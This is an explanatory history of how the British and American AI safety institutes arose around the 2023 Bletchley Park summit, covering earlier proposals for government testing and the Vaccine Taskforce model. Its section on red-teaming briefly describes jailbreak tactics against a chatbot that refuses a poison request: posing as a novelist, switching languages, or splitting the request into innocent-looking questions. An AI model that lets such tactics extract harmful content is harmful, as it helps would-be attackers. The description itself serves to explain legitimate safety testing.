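# The origins of AI safety institutes around the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

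## What is an AI safety institute, and what happened in 2023?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI systems and advises on them, without the powers of a regulator. Britain and the United States announced the first two a day apart in November 2023, around the British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced about six months earlier. The US AI Safety Institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Neither institute could license a model, fine a company or block a release, and each answered only to its own national government.

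Governments began by trying to find out what AI could do, though they more often respond to a risky technology with a law and an agency to enforce it. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper. The government gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise".

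### Models and tests

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad range of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. When the British government began to spend money on such models in April 2023, the IET, a professional body for engineers, described them in *Government invests £100m in next generation AI taskforce* as systems that gain wide-ranging abilities from huge volumes of text, images, video or audio. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, can summarise a contract, translate a letter or write a short computer program, although nobody built it for any of these jobs. A spam filter does a single job, so its maker can test it by counting the messages it sorts wrongly. Much of the difficulty of testing foundation models comes from their having no fixed list of uses that a tester could work through.

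Frontier AI was the British government's term in 2023 for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The obvious example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. The governments at the summit used nearly the same definition in their joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reproduces the passage. The declaration's definition also covers narrow systems with harmful capabilities, so a model that only designs proteins might qualify if some of those proteins were toxins. Because the definition is relative, a model drops out of the category when newer ones overtake it, even though it may be no safer than before. A body with a mandate for frontier AI therefore never finishes its work, and the companies that build the models largely decide what it must examine next.

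An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is like an exam, in which the tester asks a model several hundred chemistry questions, for example, and counts the right answers. In a more demanding evaluation, the tester gives the model a task, such as breaking into a deliberately insecure computer on a closed network, and records how far it gets. Specialists would call this a dangerous-capability evaluation because it tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful.

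The UK government expected the British institute's early evaluations to cover how AI systems could help malicious actors, effects on society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, where people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. It also conceded that evaluations might not reveal everything a system could do. A model can fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the tester asked in the wrong way, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone.

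Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. If a chatbot refuses a plain request for instructions to make a poison, for example, a red-teamer might claim to be a novelist who needs the details for a scene. If that fails, the red-teamer might try another language or spread the request over ten innocent-looking questions. In an exam-style evaluation, testers ask every model the same questions, but a red-teamer changes tactics with each answer. Red-teaming is therefore a good way to find weaknesses nobody had thought of, though it is poorly suited to comparing models.

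Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets outsiders test a model before releasing it. For example, a company might give government researchers accounts on a model for the three weeks before its launch. Government Business reported in *UK launches AI Safety Institute* that the British institute would test models both before and after release. The timing matters because a developer can still act on a bad result fairly easily before release. Afterwards, the public may already be using the model, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot take them back. Access also varies in depth. A tester with an ordinary chat window learns less than one who can examine a version without its safeguards, and a promise of "access" does not by itself specify which the tester will get.

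### Four kinds of public body

A regulator can forbid and punish. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates car safety in the United States. It runs cars carrying crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press describes in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It can also make a manufacturer recall a dangerous car and fine one that breaks the rules. An AI safety institute may run tests too, but it differs from a regulator in what can happen after a bad result.

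A standards body writes methods and specifications that others use. For example, the International Organization for Standardization defines the dimensions of A4 paper. A printer manufacturer can legally ignore them, but will struggle to sell its printers. A standards body cannot give its standards legal force, but a legislature or regulator can do so by writing them into its rules.

A research laboratory exists to find things out. Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, which had no authority over anyone who used the result. (In writing on AI the word "laboratory" often refers to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which do research and sell products as well.)

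An international agency acts for many states under an agreement among them. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its right to do so comes from treaties and agreements that those governments have accepted.

An AI safety institute is mainly a government research laboratory that also does some of the work of a standards body. It runs tests, studies how to improve them, and writes voluntary guidance for companies. It has none of a regulator's powers. If its staff discover, two weeks before a launch, that a new model gives real help with a cyberattack, they can tell the developer, warn ministers and the security services, and pass the finding to partner governments, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. The UK government said in 2023 that its institute would not be responsible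 for release decisions and would not certify any system as "safe". The American position remains similar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the US institute under its present name, describes the voluntary standards and agreements that the agency offers the industry.

An AI safety institute is a national body, not an international agency. It can share methods and results with foreign governments, but it has no right to carry out inspections abroad. This limit mattered more for Britain than for the United States, since most frontier AI companies in 2023 had their headquarters in America. The British institute could ask a firm in California to share an unreleased model but could not compel it to.

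Governments can also put several of these functions in one body. The European Union's AI Office, created in early 2024, regulates AI across the EU market and has an AI safety unit that works on evaluations of general-purpose models. Araujo and colleagues treat it as a contemporary of the first institutes but a distinct kind of body, because its mandate is much broader and stronger. The office shows that one body can do both testing and enforcement, so separating them was a choice.

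### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2024 and grouped the British and American institutes with Japan's, which was set up in February 2024, as a "first wave". They described all three as governmental, technical bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers.

All three institutes sat inside larger parts of the state. The British institute was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the US institute in NIST, and the Japanese one in an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A government tester can get sensitive knowledge that a private firm or a charity cannot easily obtain. The UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, because these require such knowledge. For example, a tester has to know what works to judge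 whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen would help an attacker, and states have good reasons to keep that knowledge secret. This is probably the best argument for a government tester, though it covers only part of what the institutes set out to test, since a university can study problems such as biased outputs without a security clearance.

The British and American institutes also hired well-regarded researchers in the field, which civil services rarely manage to do. Araujo and colleagues cite Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving as examples. Christiano, who had pioneered a method of training models on human feedback, went to the US institute. Irving, who had worked on ways for people to supervise AI systems through debate, joined the British one.

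The institutes' narrow mandate left most questions about AI to other bodies. Health authorities, for example, remained responsible for the use of AI in hospitals. Some critics thought the mandate too narrow and feared that the institutes would neglect fairness and bias, or innovation and competitiveness. Others thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or were so close to the companies that it might affect their judgement. The complaint about bias concerns emphasis more than remit, at least in Britain, where the founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate.

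Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into three functions (research, standards and cooperation), with evaluations at the centre of each. Research improves the tests, standards turn them into procedures that others can repeat, and cooperation spreads the methods and results between countries. The institutes differed a good deal in their resources and priorities. Britain's had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and its plans gave more weight to guidelines and standards. Japan's ruled out doing its own research and development and expected to draw on the work of the others. By October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, so the central role of evaluations at the other two was still mostly planned.

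The survey is also favourable to this kind of institute. It offers the opinion that the institutes benefited from being small and having no regulatory powers, which spared them bureaucratic burdens and political fights. That is plausible, but the institutes were at most eleven months old at the time. The survey also suggests that government status helped them get access to models, because a company that refused would risk tougher enforcement later. If that is right, an institute's leverage depended on the prospect of new laws and would weaken whenever companies stopped expecting them.

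### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce (the Taskforce), which was announced on 24 April, according to *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) by the law firm Akin Gump. The Taskforce was meant to build up Britain's own capability in foundation models and promote their use, with safety as one condition among several. The emphasis had shifted towards safety by June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, as chair. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he linked his new post to the coming summit on AI safety. In November, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as the Taskforce on "a permanent footing", and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

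| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The British government publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 24 April 2023 | The British government announces the Taskforce, with £100 million |
| May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of leading AI companies in Downing Street |
| June 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pledge to give Britain early or priority access to models |
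| June 2023 | The British government appoints Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | The Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1 November 2023 | The summit opens at Bletchley Park; the United States announces its institute |
| 2 November 2023 | The summit closes; Britain launches its institute |

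The British government renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The US name changed again in 2026 to include "Super Intelligence". Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed Japan in setting up institutes in 2024, and France, India and Australia announced theirs in 2025.

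## Who had proposed that governments test AI systems, and what did they ask for?

More than a year before ChatGPT's release, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments knew too little about AI to govern it well and should build up the staff and tools to measure AI systems themselves. Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Clark had been policy director at OpenAI and had recently co-founded Anthropic, another AI developer. Other writers of the period also wanted people outside the companies to check AI systems, but several of them proposed private auditors instead of governments.

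### The shortage of information

Whittlestone and Clark began with the speed of AI development. Companies were selling AI systems in mostly unregulated markets, and governments tended to notice new uses only after they were causing trouble. The pair cited facial recognition from firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake videos, biased image and language systems, and YouTube recommendation algorithms that might radicalise people. Officials who wanted to understand a new use usually convened experts. Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow and haphazard, since a government that isn't monitoring a field doesn't know when to convene them. They compared AI with inflation, which governments measure constantly because they need the figure to manage the economy.

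They also thought that much of the information already existed. AI researchers routinely publish their systems' scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions or images. The technologies that troubled governments in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, so an official who followed the benchmarks could have anticipated them. Future systems also looked partly predictable because of "scaling laws", the finding that models improve in a regular way as developers add data and computing power.

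This last point was probably too optimistic about later models. A scaling law can predict that the next model will be better overall without predicting which new skills it will have. Two years later, Clark's company, Anthropic, was more cautious. It wrote in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) that open-ended systems can behave unpredictably and that developers cannot reliably foresee every risk. If so, reading the research literature cannot replace testing each model.

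### What Whittlestone and Clark would have measured

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and the research that would lead to new ones. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as measuring repeatedly to detect changes.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example of a system in use was facial recognition. In 2018 the research project Gender Shades tested commercial products and found that they worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM responded by updating its system. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred systems, found large demographic differences in performance, and published some 1,200 supplementary pages of technical analysis. But these audits were periodic, and companies keep updating their products, so Whittlestone and Clark proposed that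 governments run such tests continuously, on products that anyone can buy.

Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches photographs of two strangers once in 10,000 tries when both are white men, and once in 1,000 tries when both are Black women. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the average is about one error in 1,800, and a police force that sees only the average will not know that one group faces ten times the risk of the other. If a government tester publishes the separate rates, the force can buy a different product. A regulator that has set a limit on such gaps can tell the seller that it has broken the rule, and a research funder can pay for a more representative collection of photographs. If the seller's next update makes the gap worse, the next round of testing will reveal it.

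The measurement doesn't determine how large a gap is acceptable, so somebody still has to make that political choice. Facial recognition is also much easier to test than a chatbot, because the tester knows the right answer for every pair of photographs.

To monitor research, Whittlestone and Clark suggested counting publications, following benchmark scores and tracking what goes into AI systems, such as data, money and computing power. One of their comparisons used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image systems often misclassify. If scores rise quickly on ImageNet but slowly on ImageNet-A, image systems are improving faster in capability than in reliability, and a government might fund research on reliability. Similarly, if publications on AI for cyberattacks rose sharply, it might spend more on defence.

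They came closest to the later concern with frontier AI when they discussed computing power. Language models trained with more of it tend to have greater potential for both benefit and harm, so a government that knew where companies were using large amounts would know early who was likely to build the most capable systems.

### Who would do the work

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core data and tools, though universities and companies could do parts of the work under contract. They expected an in-house team to produce results that policymakers could use, make the state less dependent on outsiders, and bring into the civil service people who understood the technology and could advise other departments. Their plan ranged from extra money for teams that already did similar work to a new government department.

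They recommended starting with pilot projects, each tied to a policy need. For example, a government could check which people are represented in common AI datasets and pay for new data to fill the gaps. It could also hold competitions to find weaknesses in widely used image systems, keep a national record of harm caused by AI, or work out which companies and countries control the talent, data and computing power. None of these pilots would have involved testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, which became the British institute's best-known work.

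Whittlestone and Clark raised several difficulties with their own plan. They worried most that a government might set up a measurement body with poor connections to the rest of the state, and that its figures would not inform any decisions. They proposed the pilots to address this. They accepted that metrics alone could not capture the effects of AI on society. To protect privacy, they said testers should use existing datasets and not collect new photographs of people's faces. Some fields were also hard to measure. In robotics, for example, Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that pick items off shelves, but dropped it after 2017, apparently because progress had disappointed the company.

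They also worried about industry, expecting companies to fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests if governments stayed out. But they didn't address the related problem that a company can train its system to do well on a test once the test is public.

In a footnote, they specified that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get. A government that kept to this limit could not have done any of the pre-deployment testing that ministers announced at Bletchley Park.

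### Private regulators and private auditors

The people who argued for special access had private testers in mind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommended independent auditors with privileged and secure access to a developer's private information. If a company claimed that its chatbot almost never reveals personal data, for example, an auditor could check internal records that the company would never publish and report whether the claim was true. Brundage and colleagues wanted government and civil society to hold the auditors to account, so that they had good reason to be accurate. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) made a similar case and left open how to divide the work between public and private bodies. An auditor could also publish information in anonymous or combined form, which would protect users' data and avoid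 some of the antitrust problems with rival companies sharing information directly.

Clark had earlier worked on a more ambitious private scheme with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and require them to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete for customers under government supervision. In the paper's main example, somebody attacks a commercial drone by feeding its AI model an input designed to fool it. The government might set a required level of safety against such attacks, and a private regulator would find a way to make sure its client's drones met it.

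Clark and Hadfield turned to the market because they thought governments lacked the money and talent to keep up. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017. The US National Science Foundation, which estimated it supplied 83% of the country's funding for computer science research, spent about $6 billion on all the sciences.

Clark and Hadfield acknowledged the danger that a private regulator would go easy on the companies that pay it. They discussed two cautionary examples from other industries, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They found more encouraging precedents in the private certification of medical devices and in the British system of approved regulators for lawyers. *Regulatory Markets* restated the idea in April 2023 and added the argument that private regulators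 would learn from the people who use AI.

Clark's proposal with Whittlestone a year and a half later gave the central role to the state, but the two proposals can be reconciled. A government that supervises private regulators needs technical staff of its own to tell whether the regulators are doing their job.

### The proposals of early 2023

By 2023 Clark was more worried about governments' grasp of the technology. In *Information Markets and AI Development*, a book chapter published that January, Clark (2023) argued that most governments were becoming less able to understand AI just as companies began to deploy it on a large scale. He recommended that they build systems to monitor AI publications and connect them to policymaking. He also observed that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant more and more quickly. A government that relied on them for monitoring would have to keep replacing them.

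Anthropic made a more specific request on 20 April, four days before Britain announced the Taskforce. In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), it asked Congress to raise NIST's funding for AI programmes by $15 million over the 2023 level, including $5 million NIST had already requested. The company wanted NIST to have 22 more staff, about double the existing number, and estimated that NIST had already asked for half of them. By Anthropic's count, Congress had last met NIST's AI funding request in full for fiscal year 2020.

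With the money, NIST would catalogue existing evaluations, check whether they were scientifically valid and design better ones. It could also build a testbed for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, much like the one it already ran for facial recognition. Developers would use the testbed voluntarily to find problems before release. Anthropic called the plan "shovel ready", unlike a new federal agency or a pause in AI development, and presented it as a complement to regulation. In *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Clark told VentureBeat that the plan "doesn't require anything too wild". That seems fair, but requiring so little is also the plan's main weakness, because a developer with something to hide could avoid a voluntary testbed.

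In Britain, GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, suggested a cheaper arrangement. Its *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* describes a voluntary pilot in which developers would report to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence before and during the release of certain new models. The reports would cover the results of the developers' own evaluations and how much computing power the models needed. Officials would learn of new capabilities early without running a laboratory, but they would be relying on the companies' tests.

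Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, in *A New National Purpose* (2023), which the Tony Blair Institute published on 13 June. They complained that the government's advisers had not noticed the transformer (the design behind modern language models) or its use in such models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They argued that a government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict".

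Sentinel would examine the most capable current models, develop ways to control them, and look for new kinds of AI that people could understand more easily. Blair and Hague expected it to keep some evaluations secret so that developers could not train models on the questions, a problem Whittlestone and Clark had not addressed. It might also judge when "super-intelligent" systems were likely to be no more than two years away and help coordinate a slowdown.

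At first, companies would pledge to hand over their models' code and other details. If enough countries agreed, this could become a legal duty, and a company might have to pass Sentinel's evaluations before supplying governments with a model above a certain capability level. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually of an international one.

Blair and Hague thought a laboratory like Sentinel would fail without resources close to those of the leading companies, and noted that DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google. They made separate recommendations for the Taskforce, which already existed. These included giving it more than its £100 million and having its chair report directly to the prime minister.

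| Proposal | Who would test | What | With what powers | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield | Private regulators that government supervises | AI companies' products and processes | Companies must buy the oversight | Government, which sets the required outcomes |
| Brundage and colleagues | Independent auditors | Developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness | Privileged access to private information | People outside the company who need to trust its claims |
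| Whittlestone and Clark | Government staff, with some contractors | AI products on sale and trends in research | Those of an ordinary customer | Policymakers |
| Clark | Government | Trends in AI publications | None needed | Policymakers |
| Anthropic | NIST | Large language models, before release | None; developers volunteer | Developers, government and the public |
| GovAI | The developers | New foundation models' capabilities and computing needs | None; developers report voluntarily | The Office for Artificial Intelligence |
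| Blair and Hague | A national laboratory | The most capable current models | Pledged access at first, perhaps a legal duty later | A British and later an international regulator |

### What the institutes took over and what they left out

The two institutes of 2023 drew most on the proposals for in-house government capacity. Both governments hired technical staff and put measurement ahead of new rules, as Whittlestone and Clark had recommended. The British institute's mission to "minimise surprise" recalls their warning that, without better information, new AI systems would catch policymakers unprepared. The institutes took the idea of special access from the proposals for private audit, and hoped to get that access by agreement with companies.

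Each institute also resembles a smaller version of one of the proposals from its own country. The US government put its institute in the agency that Anthropic had named, but gave it a smaller budget and staff than the increase Anthropic had asked for. The British institute, like Sentinel, focused on the most capable models, but it had nothing like DeepMind's budget and no plan to make access to the models compulsory.

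The institutes largely left out continuous monitoring of the whole field. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to know which industries were adopting AI, where it was causing harm and who controlled the computing power. An institute with a mandate for frontier AI has little reason to test a facial recognition product or count the hospitals that use diagnostic software. The narrower task has some merit, because a small team that tried to watch everything could easily have become the disconnected measurement body that Whittlestone and Clark feared. But testing models one at a time, though it shows what each can do now, is a poor way to find out what is coming or who is building it.

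In July 2023, while the Taskforce was taking shape, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* examined how the British government could monitor developments in AI and which gaps in existing monitoring it was well placed to fill. In 2026, *The Closing Window* was still calling on governments to track AI capabilities and to make companies report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

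The institutes had no audit duties either. Whittlestone and Clark expected government tests to help show whether products complied with the law, and the auditors that Brundage and colleagues described would have checked companies' claims about their own systems. But neither institute had a law to enforce, and companies had no duty to open their records to either institute.

### How the idea may have travelled

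The best-documented link between these proposals and the British institute is Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. Whittlestone and Clark thanked him, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts of their paper. He released a nearly two-hour interview with them on his podcast *Thoughts in Between* (2021) the day the paper came out. He also recommended the paper in his newsletter, where he summed up its reasoning as "what gets measured gets managed". Clifford writes on his website that he led the design work for the Taskforce, which TIME dates to the spring of 2023.

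So the man who led the design of the AI Taskforce knew the paper well. That does not prove the paper influenced him, and there are reasons to doubt that the Taskforce came directly from it. TIME names Britain's Vaccine Taskforce as the model. The AI Taskforce's original purpose was mainly to build and promote British AI, whereas the purpose of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is measurement. And after ChatGPT, many people could see that governments understood little about these systems. Blair and Hague based their own proposal on the same complaint.

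Clifford has since joined Clark's company. Chris McDonald (2026), the British science minister, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that officials learned of the plan in July 2026. Clifford then resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, so that his new role would not distract from its work. A job he took in 2026 is not evidence of his motives in 2021 or 2023.

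On the American side, Anthropic's memo on NIST provides a written link because it cites Whittlestone and Clark. But Clark led Anthropic's policy team, so he was promoting the same idea in both places, and the citation doesn't show that officials in Washington took the idea from him.

Clark worked for AI developers throughout, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, which gave him a possible conflict of interest. Voluntary, publicly funded tests suit an AI company because they can reassure its customers and give it an alternative to offer when politicians talk about licences. The rule that testers should know no more than an ordinary customer would also have protected its secrets. But Whittlestone was an academic, and both also wanted governments to check compliance with the law and publish rankings that would embarrass the makers of harmful products. The British institute asked developers for access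 before release, considerably more than the paper had recommended.

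## Why did Britain model its AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce?

The British government said its AI taskforce would copy the success of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought the country's Covid vaccines in 2020, but gave little further explanation. The most likely reason is that ministers again wanted to act quickly on a subject that few civil servants understood, and the vaccine unit was a recent case of outsiders helping the state do that. But while a government can buy vaccines, it was much less clear what the AI taskforce should produce, and within five months ministers had changed its main purpose.

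### The first plan

Ministers first promised the taskforce in March 2023, a month before they funded it, in the UK Government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, a review of foreign and defence policy. They were reacting to ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, and wanted the taskforce to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Sovereign capability means, roughly, that a country can make a technology itself or be sure of getting it from others. For example, if British hospitals came to rely on an American company's model and the government had no alternative, it would have to accept the company raising the price or withdrawing the model. Ministers put the promise in the chapter on gaining an advantage over other countries rather than the one on protecting Britain from shocks.

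The government's advisers had been pressing for something similar. In December 2022 the AI Council, a panel of experts from business and universities, sent ministers a memo calling for national capability in large language models. Its April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, warned that a few large companies led the field because building the models took so much money, data and computing power, and that the gap would become harder to close if the government waited. Government testing was part of the discussion from the start, but only a small part. Rigorous testing of what models could and couldn't do was the first of seven jobs the council listed for the new national capability. Others included helping British companies to grow, encouraging public services to use AI, and making sure the country had the AI it needed for national security.

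On 24 April, Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for the Taskforce. According to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The first pilots would start within six months. Ministers hoped AI would speed up diagnoses in hospitals and free teachers from paperwork. They cited research suggesting that widespread use could triple the growth rate of national productivity. The Taskforce would also help direct about £900 million the government had set aside for a supercomputer and other computing power. Matt Clifford would advise on the Taskforce's development until ministers found a chair.

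The plan also covered safety. Donelan said that the safety and reliability of AI systems was the greatest capability Britain could develop. She argued that people and businesses would not adopt a technology they didn't trust, so safety research would serve the larger aim of getting AI into use. Some readers took the announcement as a plan to build models. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023), published the next day, reported that the Taskforce would develop them.

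### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

Ministers created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 inside the business department. The business secretary asked Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, to provide scientific and clinical leadership, according to the UK Government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). In May, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who specialised in medicines, as its first chair. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020 Achievements and Future Strategy* (2020) lists the three objectives Johnson set: get promising vaccines for Britain as quickly as possible, help supply other countries, and prepare British industry for future pandemics.

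The Vaccine Taskforce's specialists gave each candidate vaccine a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective, so they decided to buy several. If a government orders seven vaccines, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). If each has only a 5% chance, that figure falls to about 30%. Real vaccines are not fully independent, because two that use the same technology may fail for the same reason, so the taskforce spread its orders over four types of vaccine.

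The Vaccine Taskforce began with about 190 candidate vaccines. It dropped those that could not start clinical trials in 2020, cut the rest to a shortlist of 23, and examined 12 first. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, reviewed the work while it was under way. Its *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that by 8 December 2020 the government had signed contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The government had agreed to pay £914 million of this before the regulator had approved any vaccine. Only one of the five contracts promised a full refund of the upfront payment if the vaccine was not approved.

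Bingham reported directly to the prime minister and was not accountable to the business or health departments. But she could not commit billions of pounds on her own. The Treasury raised the sum that the business department could approve for a single investment from £70 million to £150 million. A panel of four ministers considered anything larger, including the vaccine contracts. The department also cut the time it took to handle large proposals from four weeks to between seven and nine days. The "delegated authority" that ministers later wanted to copy therefore consisted mostly of higher spending limits for a department and quick decisions by ministers.

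The government had set up the Vaccine Taskforce because it feared that civil servants lacked the knowledge to secure vaccines quickly. By December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service.

Britain was the first country to approve the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and began using it on 8 December 2020. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021, although the Vaccine Taskforce shares the credit with scientists, manufacturers and the health service. *Report finds UK Vaccine Taskforce worked "decisively" in fight against COVID-19* (Rees, 2020) describes an independent review by Richard Sykes, a former chair of a London hospital trust, which praised the taskforce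 for acting decisively and quickly. Sykes succeeded Bingham as chair of the taskforce soon afterwards.

The auditors were more reserved, and did not judge whether the purchases were good value for money. They found that officials had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made it harder to see why they had chosen one over another. In four of the five contracts, the government had accepted unlimited liability for successful legal claims over side effects. Public Health England, which helped to run the country's other vaccination programmes, complained that the unit's senior boards did not always include anyone with experience of getting vaccines to patients. The agency gained regular senior representation only in September 2020.

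### Where the comparison breaks down

| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Vaccines for Britain, supplies for other countries, readiness for future pandemics | At first, British capability and wider use of AI; by September 2023, mainly assessing the risks of frontier AI |
| Measure of success | The regulator approves a vaccine and the doses arrive | No agreed measure |
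| Buyer or researcher | Buyer, with some funding for trials and factories | Planned partly as a buyer; became mainly a research team |
| Budget | £5.2 billion agreed in 2020, later £6.1 billion | £100 million to start |
| Authority | Chair reports to the prime minister; department has higher spending limits; ministers approve the largest deals | Chair reports to the prime minister and technology secretary; ordinary Treasury controls |
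| Staff | About 200 by December 2020, some 80 from outside the civil service | Ten specialist AI researchers by September 2023, alongside civil servants |
| Lifespan | April 2020 to September 2022, when other bodies took over its work | April to November 2023, when it became the British institute |

The Vaccine Taskforce had to secure enough doses of at least one vaccine that worked. An independent regulator would decide whether a vaccine was good enough to use, and the taskforce could hand over its work and close once enough people had been able to get their doses. The AI Taskforce had no comparable endpoint. No accepted trial could show that a foundation model was safe, and there was no regulator to rule on the result. The AI Taskforce's researchers would have to devise the tests as well as run them, and do both again when companies released more capable models.

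The portfolio approach also works poorly for risk. Buying more vaccines raised the chance of success because only one had to work. But if a government tests seven AI models and finds six harmless, the seventh may still help someone carry out a serious attack, and testing more models does not make up for missing that danger.

The Vaccine Taskforce's spending gave it more leverage over companies than the AI Taskforce had. Vaccine makers wanted large orders, so the government could ask for trial data and delivery dates in return, though a few companies still did not answer its requests for information. The AI Taskforce wanted to examine products that companies could sell without its help. Its entire budget was smaller than the £150 million that the business department could approve for a single vaccine investment.

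The April plan for the AI Taskforce had more in common with the Vaccine Taskforce's third objective, building up British industry, where the record was more mixed. Some of the spending on factories brought quick results. One site in Oxfordshire made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses. But the government also put £141 million into expanding and speeding up a new national vaccine manufacturing centre. The pandemic response did not end up needing the centre, and its board decided to sell it to a private company in April 2022. Another new plant, in Essex, made no Covid vaccines and turned to other medicines. Ministers who wanted to build a national AI capability might have learned as much from these factories as from the famous contracts.

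The staffing method did carry over. In both cases the government lacked specialists, put an outsider with investment experience in charge, and gave that person direct access to the prime minister. This is a sensible way to start a technical team quickly, but it offers much less guidance on what the team should do once it exists.

The AI Taskforce mostly did not inherit the Vaccine Taskforce's financial freedom. In June 2023 the UK government promised that it would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. By September its spending was subject to the same Treasury controls as any other spending by DSIT, and the department's most senior civil servant answered for it. The June promise therefore did not amount to a special right to spend, though this may be less of a contradiction than it seems. The Vaccine Taskforce was also formally accountable through the usual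 civil service channels, and a team that mainly pays salaries has less need than a vaccine buyer to approve £150 million in a week.

### A start-up inside government

Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce on 18 June. He had founded Songkick, a concert listings company, and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the progress of AI since 2018. He was unpaid and continued his existing work. On 12 September, he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his instructions from Sunak were to report to him and the technology secretary, and to quickly build a research team that could help the government understand what safeguards AI needed (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

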